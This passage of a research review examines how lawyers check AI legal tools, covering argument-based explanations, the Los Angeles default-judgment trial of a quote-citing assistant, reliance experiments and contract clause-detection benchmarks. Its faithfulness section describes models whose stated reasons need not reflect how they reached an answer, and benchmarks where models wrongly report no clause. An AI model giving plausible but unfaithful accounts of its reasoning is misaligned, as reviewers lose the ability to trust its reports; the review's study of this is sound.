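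A contrast gives the lawyer a fact to look for. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) explain in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Here the difference is notice, so if clause 19 of the storage contract promises 30 days' notice by email, the lawyer can reject the reason or at least ask which clause prevails.

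A fair clause to compare with is hard to find. CLAUDETTE's data contains no unilateral-change clause graded as fair, so a tool that relied on it would have no fair example to show. A language model could write one, but then the lawyer would also have to check whether that clause is fair. The clauses contrasted in the table also differ in two ways, so she can't tell from them whether notice alone would be enough to make a clause fair.

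A rule lets a lawyer accept or reject each condition separately. She can confirm in seconds that the company wrote the terms in advance, and spend her time on whether the imbalance is significant. But she has to check the rule itself as well as its application. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares how two language models turned Article 3 of the directive into formal logic. The two versions differed on when a term counts as "not individually negotiated". One accepted either of two conditions, and the other required both. The directive's annex doesn't determine the risk class either, because it lists terms that "may be unfair", as *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) points out.

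Rules also have exceptions, and a tool that ignores them will produce many false findings. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) have an AI model study errors on 240 to 480 labelled examples and write numbered rules, each with a condition under which it doesn't apply. A second model checks the exceptions before the violations and gives the number of the rule it applied. On CLAUDETTE's clauses and two sets of social media posts, the rules raised a standard accuracy measure by 4.2 to 11.1 points over the official policy text alone. A lawyer who disagrees with a rule could correct it once for all later clauses. A rule number is not legal authority, though, because a model inferred the rule from examples.

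Only arguments for and against routinely give the lawyer reasons against the risk class. They also suit clauses whose fairness depends on context. Lippi and colleagues give the example of a clause that lets either party terminate the contract, which might be fair in general but unfair if the user would lose purchased apps or an email address. For the storage service, an argument that users could lose years of photos would prompt the lawyer to check whether they can download them before leaving.

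A list of pros and cons takes the longest to read and doesn't settle which side wins. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe a way to represent a precedent as a rule favouring the claimant, a rule favouring the defendant, and a priority rule for when they conflict. The list has no priority rule, so the lawyer has to supply one. Leaving this to the lawyer seems right when the law on a clause is unsettled, but wasteful when the courts have already ruled on it.

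### The experiment on illegal-content reports

The best test of arguments against a conventional explanation comes from a different legal task. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and a report must explain why the content is illegal. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) studied 450 people in Germany, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They were not recruited as lawyers.

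Each participant saw a mock social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. The illegal posts involved banned symbols, drug sales, incitement to crime or incitement to hatred. To report a post, participants chose the provision of German law that it broke and wrote an explanation. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of 150. The first group worked without AI. The second saw a single provision recommended by the AI, already highlighted, with a short reason. The third saw the AI's arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

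| | One explained recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point advantage when the AI was wrong is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The 4.7-point disadvantage when it was right could be due to chance, although the results do not establish that the two formats were equally accurate.

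If both differences are real, the better format depends on how often the tool is wrong. With a tool that is wrong 30% of the time, about 80% of decisions would be correct with arguments and 74% with a single recommendation. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, the figures would be about 82% and 85% respectively. The two formats would lead to equally accurate decisions with a tool that is wrong about one time in seven. Even with a more accurate tool, a legal team might prefer arguments if accepting a wrong class does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

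Wrong suggestions misled people most when they were close to the correct answer, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. The arguments also helped most against these errors. When the AI suggested a provision unrelated to the post, more people noticed the mistake, whichever format they saw. Contract tools probably make many close errors, because neighbouring risk classes are easy to confuse.

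It's less clear that the arguments themselves made the difference. The two formats also differed in whether the AI highlighted an answer in advance, and removing the highlight might have been enough. The researchers gave the wrong provision the stronger argument, and often gave the others weak or placeholder text. Encouragingly, most participants still chose correctly, but some may have done so by ignoring the arguments. A follow-up that showed several provisions without arguments would help separate the two effects.

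Two trained annotators rated participants' written explanations for legal content and depth of reasoning, and found no reliable difference between the three groups. The arguments helped people choose a provision but didn't help them justify the choice. This is a serious gap for a lawyer, who may have to defend the risk class to a client or a court.

Lawyers might do better than these participants when given a single recommendation, since they should know the difference between neighbouring provisions. They might also be more confident and read the opposing arguments less carefully. The sample was probably more careful than the general public, because the researchers excluded people who reported harmless posts.

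### The case for argument-based explanations

Prajescu and Confalonieri claim that arguments suit law better than other forms of explanation because legal conclusions are defeasible, meaning they hold until a stronger reason defeats them. The photo storage clause looks unfair until someone finds the promise of notice in clause 19, and it may look unfair again if clause 30 lets the provider withdraw that promise. A highlighted word can't show these changes, and a single rule can show them only if its author foresaw the exceptions.

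Prajescu and Confalonieri prefer computational argumentation, in which software represents each argument and its conflicts with the others, then works out which conclusions hold. A lawyer could add the argument about clause 19 and see whether the risk class changes. Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge that the method still needs testing in judicial settings.

Computational argumentation derives the risk class from the arguments by stated steps. A language model can also write pros and cons, but it can assign the class first and write the arguments afterwards, and even when the arguments come first, the class need not depend on them. The reporting experiment used pros and cons written by a language model, so it is stronger evidence for presenting arguments in that format than for deriving the class by computational argumentation.

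### Whether the stated reason produced the class

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if it convinces a person. An explanation can be one without being the other. *Combining Transformers with Natural Language Explanations* (2021), which continued the work on legal rationales, reports that one model correctly flagged an arbitration clause while barely using the rationales that were meant to explain its answer.

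Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found the opposite problem. They trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and used two methods to extract the passages behind each prediction. To measure faithfulness, they checked whether the model's confidence held when it was given only those passages and fell when they were removed. The passages scored well, but when a legal expert reviewed ten cases, the model's reasons differed substantially from those a lawyer would give. Ten cases is a small sample, but the result fits earlier work by Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*. They compared the past cases that most influenced a model with the ones judges relied on, and the highest correlation was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement.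 Models that predicted outcomes better weren't necessarily closer to judges in their use of precedent.

Both studies examined classifiers, whose workings researchers can probe directly. Studies of reasons written by language models have often relied on expert ratings, which can be high. In *PROSLEX* (2026), legal experts gave GPT-4's explanations of which Indian statutes applied an average of 3.91 out of 4. In *Vichara* (2026), three practising advocates rated explanations of predicted appeal outcomes for clarity, usefulness and how well they linked together, and preferred a different model from the one that scored best on automatic measures. These ratings measure plausibility, so a model that reacted to the words "at any time" and then wrote an excellent paragraph about notice would score as well as one that had relied on notice.

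One reply is that faithfulness doesn't matter much, because a lawyer needs a justification that holds in law, whatever produced it. Namazov and colleagues cite a version of this view, which requires explanations of decisions but not of machines' internal processes. The reply seems right for a single clause that a lawyer can check fully. If she confirms that the storage contract allows changes without notice, that no other clause requires notice, and that the directive applies, she has an argument she can use in court, just as she would if she had checked a colleague's hunch.

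The reply is weaker when the law is unsettled. A language model can argue competently that the clause is unfair and also that it is fair, so a good argument for the class is poor evidence that the class is right. A lawyer who sees only the argument for the class may accept it because nothing in it is false.

It also fails when she relies on the tool for clauses she hasn't read. Suppose she checks 50 flagged clauses, finds that the reasons about missing notice are all sound, and concludes that the tool reliably detects missing notice. If the tool is reacting to the phrase "at any time", it may miss a clause such as "The version on our website applies, whatever you accepted earlier". *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (2025) reports that later work found earlier classifiers of unfair clauses highly sensitive to this kind of rewording.

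She can test for this without access to the model. If she adds 30 days' notice to the clause and runs the tool again, the class or at least the reason should change. If she rewords the clause but keeps its meaning, both should stay the same. The test isn't conclusive, because a clause can be unfair on several grounds and adding notice removes only one. But if a tool fails the test repeatedly, she shouldn't generalise from its reasons.

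The test works only for facts she thinks of changing. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used an opaque model to look for fraud. The model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities told families to repay money they had supposedly claimed by fraud. If the model had also given a true and legally relevant reason for each flag, such as a missing document, an official reviewing one file at a time could have approved every reason without learning that nationality had affected which files were flagged.

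## Source passages beside each finding: the Los Angeles default judgment trial

A lawyer who can't tell whether a stated reason produced a risk class can still check the finding if the tool shows her the text behind it. The fullest test of this comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, published in July 2026 by a team based at Stanford, describes a tool that puts quotations from the case file beside each finding, and reports a randomised trial of people who worked with and without it.

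A default judgment is a ruling issued for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded to the lawsuit. Defendants respond to only 6% of the debt collection cases filed at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. The study covers cases brought by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders and sue the people who owe the money. If the defendant doesn't dispute the claim, only the court can notice that the debt buyer hasn't proved it.

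The court's staff review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year by hand. Its research attorneys, the lawyers who assist the judges, spend about four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen requirements. The average file in the study has about 55 pages.

### Seven requirements and an audit of 188 judgments

The researchers worked with the court's judges and research attorneys to write instructions for checking seven requirements, most of them from California's law on debt buyers. Several involve the charge-off, when the original lender writes off the debt as a loss.

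| Requirement | What the reviewer confirms | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Request matches complaint | The debt buyer asks for no more than it claimed in the complaint | The court reduces the sum |
| Agreement to debt | The complaint includes a contract, or a statement showing that the defendant used or paid the account | The debt buyer amends its papers |
| Sworn declaration | Someone who knows the business records has signed a statement under penalty of perjury | The court refuses judgment |
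| Charge-off balance | The complaint states the balance at charge-off, and sworn evidence supports it | The debt buyer amends its papers |
| Last payment date and time limit | The complaint states the date, sworn evidence supports it, and the debt buyer sued within four years | The court refuses judgment if the claim is too late; otherwise the debt buyer amends |
| Debtor address | The complaint gives the debtor's name and last known address, and sworn evidence supports them | The debt buyer amends its papers |
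| Chain of title | The complaint names every buyer of the debt since charge-off, and sworn evidence supports the chain | The court refuses judgment if the evidence is missing; otherwise the debt buyer amends |

The team then audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum, and 32% had errors that the debt buyer should have corrected first. The researchers estimate that Los Angeles may issue more than a thousand erroneous debt judgments a year. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have barred judgment, but the court had refused none of the 92 on such grounds.

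Trained law students checked the cases for the audit, taking an average of 14 minutes per case. Three students reviewed each case independently, and their majority view served as the correct answer in the trial. They disagreed on five requirements, with agreement on these ranging from 88% to 97%. The majority answers are therefore good but not perfect, and some of the errors in the trial may be reasonable disagreements.

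### How the Default Assistant reaches a recommendation

The researchers call their tool the Default Assistant. It divides each requirement into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint states a last payment date, and works through the same steps for each one:

1. Software converts the PDF filings, some of which are scans, into text and stores them page by page, so that tables stay in one piece.
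2. A search picks out the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant to the question.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model extracts the quotes and tables needed to answer it.
4. Software looks for each extract in the file, ignoring small differences such as spacing. If it finds the passage, it substitutes the file's own wording for the model's. If it doesn't, it discards the extract.
5. The model receives only the confirmed extracts and writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that cites them.

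If the answer to any of the smaller questions is "not satisfied", the whole requirement fails.

Many AI tools write an answer and its citations together, or write the answer first and look for support afterwards. Searching afterwards may turn up a passage that merely sounds right. The Stanford paper cites a 2024 study by Slobodkin and colleagues in which choosing the evidence first led to fewer unsupported claims than writing the answer and citations together. Earlier work by three of the Stanford researchers also found that choosing the evidence first produced more precise and complete citations than commercial systems did.

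Starting from quotes also limits what can influence the recommendation, because the model's last step uses a few confirmed passages rather than the whole file. This may help explain the results of a fairness test in which the researchers replaced defendants' names in 155 cases with names typical of different races and genders. The tool's accuracy differed between groups by at most 0.8 percentage points. The researchers didn't test other details that could introduce bias, such as addresses and spending patterns.

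The fourth step rules out invented quotes, but a real quote can still mislead if the model misreads it or the search missed a page that contradicts it. The step could also miss a scanned "3" that the software converted to an "8", since the software may be comparing the quote with its own faulty text. The reviewer would notice that error only by looking at the scan.

The screen makes it easy to check a finding against its source. In one example from the study, the question is whether the complaint states the date of the last payment. Below it are the tool's recommendation ("Satisfied"), a sentence giving the date as 4 December 2022, and the line of the complaint that contains the date. A link opens page 2 of the complaint with the passage highlighted. The reviewer then chooses "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". She sees the tool's answer before giving her own, although deciding first reduces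 over-reliance on the tool.

### Results of the trial

The trial took four hours and involved 66 law students, including 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's research attorneys. The researchers randomly assigned the students to work with or without the Default Assistant. Both groups used the same checklist and case files, and each student was to review 12 cases with a limit of ten minutes per case. The analysis covers 204 case evaluations per group. (Twelve cases each would make 792 evaluations in total, almost twice the 408 analysed, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

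Students with the tool were right on about 94% of requirements, compared with 88% for those without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points before rounding. They also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement, which cut the time for all seven from about 5.8 minutes to 4.3. Their confidence rose by only 2.2 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. This is reassuring, given the overconfidence in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

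The averages conceal large differences between requirements. In the table below, recall is the share of real defects that the students found.

| Requirement | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy of tool alone | Accuracy with tool | Time saved | Recall without and with tool (number of defects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% | 91% → 97% (32) |
| Charge-off balance | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% | 79% → 86% (14) |
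| Debtor address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% | 68% → 63% (19) |
| Chain of title | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% | 50% → 50% (6) |
| Agreement to debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% | No defects |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% | No defects |
| Request matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% | 61% → 94% (18) |

Gains in accuracy were statistically significant only for the first three requirements. Based on the published rates, students without the tool made about 105 errors on these requirements, and students with it made about 51. Wrong rejections, where a student marked a satisfied requirement as unsatisfied, fell from about 93 to 41, while missed defects fell only from 12 to 10. The researchers built the tool to help a court catch defective cases, but on these requirements it mostly helped students find evidence that the requirement was satisfied.

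This makes the benefit to the court harder to predict. A court that refused none of 92 requests has few wrong rejections to prevent, so the tool would improve its accuracy mainly by catching more defects. The researchers are more optimistic, arguing that their unaided students were already inclined to reject cases, which left the tool less room to improve results than it might have in court. Both groups of students had a checklist. Of the 11 defects serious enough to bar judgment, students caught about eight without the tool and nine with it. A checklist, some training and more time might therefore give the court much of the improvement without any AI, although unaided students also wrongly rejected 18% of the cases without such a defect.

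On the last requirement in the table, whether the request matches the complaint, students with the tool found 17 of 18 defects, compared with 11 without it. They also made about five more wrong rejections, so their accuracy barely changed. The researchers caution that the increase in defects found comes from only one or two cases, because several students sometimes reviewed the same case. The tool alone was more accurate than the students using it (93% against 91%), so they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

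The students with the tool did slightly better than the tool alone on the other six requirements. Averaged over all seven, they were about one point more accurate, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The tool alone could therefore have produced most of the improvement over unaided work. A court would still need a person to make the decision, but this trial is weak evidence that the person improves accuracy.

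The researchers measured over-reliance by comparing how many of the tool's wrong recommendations the aided students corrected with how many of the same items unaided students got right. This fits the narrow definition of over-reliance. The tool was wrong in about 104 of 1,428 recommendations, judging by its accuracy on each requirement. The aided students corrected most of these errors, but they generally got fewer of these items right than the unaided students did. The loss was small and appeared across requirements, and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed it.

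### Why quotes help more with "satisfied" than "not satisfied"

A tool saves roughly the time needed to find an answer minus the time needed to check it. The four requirements with the largest savings all involve searching several pages for a particular fact, such as a date or an address. Once the tool has quoted the fact, the reviewer can read it in a few seconds. For agreement to debt, the evidence is usually in one place, so the tool saves little searching. For chain of title, quotes can show each sale of the debt, but the reviewer still has to work out whether the sales form an unbroken chain. The time savings on these two requirements could be due to chance.

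Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) turns this into a general theory. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person check the AI's answer, whether or not it describes how the AI reached that answer. They sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed checking. In all five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three simpler information, such as a confidence score, had the same effect. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, so an independent sorting might fit the theory less well.

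Fok and Weld use a maze as their main example. If an AI says a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can follow the line and confirm it. If the path runs into a wall, the AI's answer may still be right, because there could be another way out. If the AI says there is no way out, no single path can prove it. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability.

Many of the court's requirements work the same way. A quoted line can prove that the complaint states a last payment date, but not that the evidence fails to support the debtor's address, because the supporting document might be on a page that the search didn't return. To confirm "not satisfied", the reviewer has to look through the file herself, so the tool saves her little work. She may also be tempted to accept the recommendation because there is no quoted passage to disagree with.

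Other defects are contradictions, which quotes can prove. If the amount claimed is $3,000 in the complaint but $3,400 in the request, two short quotes are enough to show the mismatch. A quoted payment date five years before the lawsuit would show that the claim is too late, if the date is right.

The trial's results fit this distinction. Recall rose most for the requirement checked by comparing the request with the complaint, where a defect is a contradiction. It didn't improve for debtor address or chain of title, where a defect is often missing evidence. The large fall in wrong rejections also fits, because a quote can show a student evidence she had overlooked. But with so few defects, the differences in recall could easily be due to chance.

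The students may have been more accurate simply because they followed the tool's good advice, rather than because they saw the quotes. Their accuracy improved most where the tool alone most outperformed unaided students. A third group that saw the recommendations without the quotes would have helped to separate these effects, but the trial had only two groups.

An easy improvement would be for the tool to list the pages it searched whenever it recommends "not satisfied". If it had searched ten pages of a 55-page file, the reviewer would know which 45 were left to check. The same list would help a contract lawyer whose tool reports that a supplier has made no promise about data security.

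### Highlights, summaries and links

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) compared AI summaries with AI highlighting. They asked 206 students at nine American law schools to read three legal complaints and answer questions about the facts and allegations. Some students saw a one-sentence summary of each complaint, some saw highlighting in the text, some saw both, and some saw neither.

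Students with highlighting alone took an average of 941 seconds, 29.7% less than the 1,338 seconds for those with no help. Summaries alone made no difference, and students with both were slower than those with highlighting alone. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group. The students also gave similar opinions of each complaint's merits and wrote explanations of similar length.

A one-sentence summary leaves out the details needed to answer the questions, so the reader has to go to the complaint anyway. Highlighting keeps her reading the complaint itself, which is enough when the task is to find facts rather than justify a risk class.

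Still, it isn't clear why the highlighting worked. The model that wrote the summaries also produced the highlighting, with the darkest shading on the words that most influenced the summary. Students with highlighting were no better at questions whose answers it covered, and they made the same kinds of mistakes as the other students. Nielsen and colleagues also used only complaints for which two attorneys had judged the AI's summary ready to publish, so the experiment can't show what happens when the highlighting comes from a model that has misunderstood the document.

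An earlier study by Norkute and colleagues, which Nielsen and colleagues describe, was closer to legal review. Two attorneys checked AI summaries of complaints, and the same kind of highlighting cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per document. A second kind, which marked words found in both the summary and the complaint, saved no time. With two participants, this is weak evidence that small design choices matter.

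*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of sources on over-reliance more clearly. The researchers gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three web links, both, or neither.

| What accompanied the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
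|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Showing people only links cut their agreement with wrong answers by ten points, while showing them only explanations raised it. When people had both, they agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they had neither. Agreement was so high throughout because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

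Most people (189 of the 308) never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question, although more careful people may simply have been more likely to click.

The Default Assistant avoids part of this problem by showing the quote on screen, so a reviewer can read it without clicking. But it also shows a fluent explanation above the quote, which could cancel some of the benefit if lawyers react as these participants did. A legal team could test this by hiding the explanation until the reviewer has read the quote and made her own decision.

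*JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links AI explanations to passages in Chinese court judgments. Sixteen people without legal training finished their tasks faster with it than with a PDF and felt they understood the decisions better, but their scores on comprehension questions weren't reliably higher.

### Law students and practising lawyers

The Los Angeles participants were new to debt cases, whereas court staff may have reviewed hundreds. Experienced staff might spot the tool's errors sooner, or they might need it less. Staff also have about four minutes per case, compared with ten in the trial. A shorter limit could make the tool more valuable, because an unaided reviewer wouldn't have time to search the file. It could also shrink the time savings, since both groups would reach the limit. The trial's software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied,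 which would usually have been correct, so rushed students may have looked more accurate than they were.

Each student used the tool in a single session, which is too short for habits to form. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations may stop reading the quotes, and better models could make this more likely. GPT-4.1 is now well behind the leading models. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that legal AI has improved substantially, but that strong results on individual tasks don't yet mean reliable work on demanding tasks with many steps. The Default Assistant's seven narrow questions are the easier kind of task.

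The trial also provides little evidence about risk classes, because the tool answers yes or no and the researchers decided in advance how serious each defect is. A quote from the payroll contract can show that the supplier's liability is capped at one year's fees, but not that the cap is "high risk" for this company.

Other experiments with law students found that AI had mixed effects on the quality of their work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster at realistic legal tasks but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. A later trial with 127 students tested newer tools, including one that retrieves legal sources, and found better work on four of six tasks, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025). That result weakens the Stanford team's suggestion that their study may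 be the first to show meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy from using AI for a legal task, though the two studies measured quality differently.

*AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, from the University of Minnesota Law School, describes an experiment in which students revised their own memos with AI. Students with weak drafts often improved them, but those with strong drafts sometimes made them worse. An experienced lawyer reviewing a risk rating is more like the students with strong drafts, so more help may not improve the review.

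The largest trial with practising professionals gave AI to trial judges in Pakistan. It covered 1,559 judges in 118 courts, roughly half of the country's trial judges, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash registered their design and analysis before running it. With targeted training, the tool led to about 6% more resolved cases a year in a typical district, and appeals fell slightly. The training seemed to move judges away from asking open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to check, and towards improving their text. That is consistent with Fok and Weld's theory, but a count of resolved cases doesn't show how often judges noticed that the AI was wrong.

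Studies of practising lawyers are smaller or less rigorous. In Chien and Kim's field study of 91 legal aid lawyers, which AI World summarises, those who received personal support with AI tools reported better results than those who didn't. These results were self-reported. The British law firm Ashurst ran a five-month experiment with its own lawyers and found that AI cut drafting time by about half, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers’ Drafting Time in Half, UK’s Ashurst Says*. The Stanford paper also mentions a 2025 test of a tool for checking software data licences, in which four intellectual property lawyers saved substantial time, but the researchers didn't quantify any change in accuracy.

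A 2025 benchmark tested lawyers and AI tools separately on drafting tasks. The lawyers produced reliable first drafts in 56.7% of tasks, and the best of them in 70%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025). Several tools matched or beat the lawyers' average. The accompanying survey of 72 lawyers who use AI is more relevant to how lawyers review its output. Asked what would most increase their use of AI, 35% chose easier checking of its output and 21% chose better accuracy, according to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025).

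Interviews suggest that AI is most promising for the same kind of work that benefited most in Los Angeles. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people with experience of public defence (legal representation for defendants who can't afford a lawyer) in the United States. The interviewees saw the most promise in searching large volumes of digital evidence and the least in courtroom work and defence strategy, and they wanted human checking to be mandatory. Most hadn't used AI professionally, so their views were mainly expectations.

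The Stanford team is planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court. The study would be most informative if it tracked how often staff catch the tool's wrong recommendations in the first and last months, and counted wrong "satisfied" and wrong "not satisfied" recommendations separately. Since serious defects appear in only about 4% of cases, the court would probably need to plant some known defects to have enough to study.

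## Missed risks: clause-detection tests and sampling checks

Planting known defects is one way to count what a reviewer misses. Another is to run a tool on contracts in which people have already marked the important clauses. Most such tests use the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), a public collection of 510 commercial contracts that companies filed with the US securities regulator. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of special training, supervised by experienced lawyers, marked passages in 41 categories, from governing law to uncapped liability. The labels also show which categories a contract lacks, so researchers can count both missed risks and false alarms.

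### How ContractEval counts a missed clause

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on the 102 contracts in CUAD's test set. For each contract and clause category, the model received the full text and a question, such as whether either party's liability is uncapped. It had to quote the sentences that answered the question or return "no related clause". About 30% of the questions had an answer in the contract.

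A quotation counted as correct only if it covered the whole marked passage, and a partial quotation counted as a miss. If the contract had no relevant clause, any quotation counted as a false alarm. The researchers also measured how often a model wrongly returned "no related clause", which they called "laziness". This rate ranged from 0% to 31%.

| Model | Returned "no related clause" when one existed | Quoted the whole clause | False alarms per 100 clauses quoted in full |
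|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 70% | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 60% | 120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 70% | 160 |
| Qwen3 8B (compressed) | 31% | 35% | 40 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 30% | 640 |

The last two columns are approximate. They follow from the paper's F1 and F2 scores, which combine misses and false alarms in different proportions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never missed a clause completely, but it failed to quote the whole clause about three times in ten. Some of the missing words were probably harmless, but others could matter as much as a missing clause. If a tool quotes a liability limit without its exceptions, the lawyer sees real contract text but is misled about when the limit applies.

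Gemma 3 4B has a perfect score in the first column because it usually quoted something whether or not the contract had the clause. The researchers call this result impressive, but a tool that flags everything misses nothing and saves the lawyer no reading, so a low miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

Results also varied by category. GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 score of about 0.9 out of 1 for governing law, but scored near zero for uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property, and the notice needed to stop a renewal. The schedule in the payroll contract poses the same kind of risk as the uncapped liability clauses, because it makes the company cover third-party claims without limit.

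The scores for rare clauses, however, are based on very few contracts. Tekin (2026) found in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* that only nine of the 41 categories have at least 30 test contracts with the clause and 30 without it. Source code escrow appears in one test contract and price restrictions in none. A perfect score can also mislead when it comes from few contracts. An older model that Tekin tested raised no false alarms in the 19 contracts without a governing law clause, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

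Tekin's results also show that a tool set to find more clauses returns more false positives. The older model's thresholds were set to find 90% of clauses in a set of training contracts. In the test contracts, it found 82% and returned about 300 passages per contract, of which only one in five matched a marked clause.

### Newer models and open-ended review

Newer models have replaced the ones in ContractEval. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) ran four later models on all 510 CUAD contracts, three times each. They counted a clause as found if the model reported it as present, a looser test than ContractEval's.

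| Model | Present clauses missed | Absent clauses reported as present | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.8% | 13.4% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% | 89.0% |

In a contract with 13 of the 41 clause types, which is about average, Gemini 3 Flash would miss about 0.6 clauses and report five that aren't there. GPT-5.2 would miss one or two and wrongly report three.

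Of the four models tested, the one with the highest overall accuracy missed the most clauses, so a legal team that chose its tool by accuracy would have picked the worst one for missed risks. Most clause types are absent from most contracts, so a model that leans towards answering "absent" is usually right. Llama 3.3 missed 53% of clauses about amounts, such as liability caps.

Yadav and Gurugubelli also had an AI judge compare the content of each detected clause with the experts' label. It rejected about half of the clauses, but no lawyers validated its decisions, so the kinds of error it found are probably more informative than the number. GPT-5.2 more often added a condition that wasn't in the contract, while Qwen3 32B more often dropped one that was, which is harder for a lawyer to notice.

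Having several AI agents check each other's work through debate cut the number of invented clauses by 45% across 120 contracts, but lowered the share of missed clauses only from 15.8% to 14.4%.

*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 24 contracts that lawyers had labelled for 26 common terms. Recall was 90% for GPT-5.4 and 86% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers work for Onit, whose model had the best overall score. They used only contracts in which a preliminary AI pass had found at least 22 of the 26 terms, which probably excluded some contracts with terms that are hard to find.

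All these tests specify what the model should look for. Reviewing a contract without that guidance seems much harder, even for recent models. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) compared models on Japanese legal tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the frontier benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 171 out of 175 on the multiple-choice section of the 2026 bar exam, but covered only 48% of the checklist points in a contract review task built from the Japanese government's model contracts. The other 52% aren't all missed risks, since a sensible reviewer might leave out some of those points. Still, a lawyer who asks a tool about each clause type in turn will probably miss less than one who asks it to "list the risks".

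### What lawyers miss

A 10% miss rate is hard to judge without knowing how often lawyers miss clauses. ContractEval concludes that most of its models perform comparably to junior legal assistants, but it tested no assistants. Lincoln and colleagues report that in their earlier study, *Better Call GPT*, language models matched or exceeded the accuracy of junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers on contract review.

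The 2025 drafting benchmark, in which several AI tools matched or beat the lawyers' average, also recorded who warned of legal risks. In its high-risk scenarios, specialised legal tools gave an explicit warning in 83% of their drafts and general tools in 55%, according to LawNext. The lawyers, who had ten years' experience on average, gave no such warnings. In one example, the AI tools flagged a penalty clause as possibly unenforceable under New York law. A lawyer might normally raise such a point in a call or a covering email, so these results probably exaggerate the difference. The lawyers did better at combining sources. In one task, only a lawyer extracted the parties' complete details from a screenshot.

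Lawyers can also be worse than AI at working out what a contract leaves unsaid. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) asked people and language models to predict how to fill gaps in contracts. Lawyers were right nearly 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and most other models scored above 80%. However, the test used only three scenarios, and in one of them the models did no better than lay readers.

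The most useful number would be the share of risks that a lawyer and a tool both miss. Suppose a lawyer misses 20% of risks and a tool misses 10%. If their misses were unrelated, together they would miss only 2%. But if the lawyer reads the tool's output first and checks nothing else, the combined miss rate could be close to 10%. This is another reason for lawyers to read at least the most important clauses before the tool's output.

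### The LENS-CRAFT study of generated clauses

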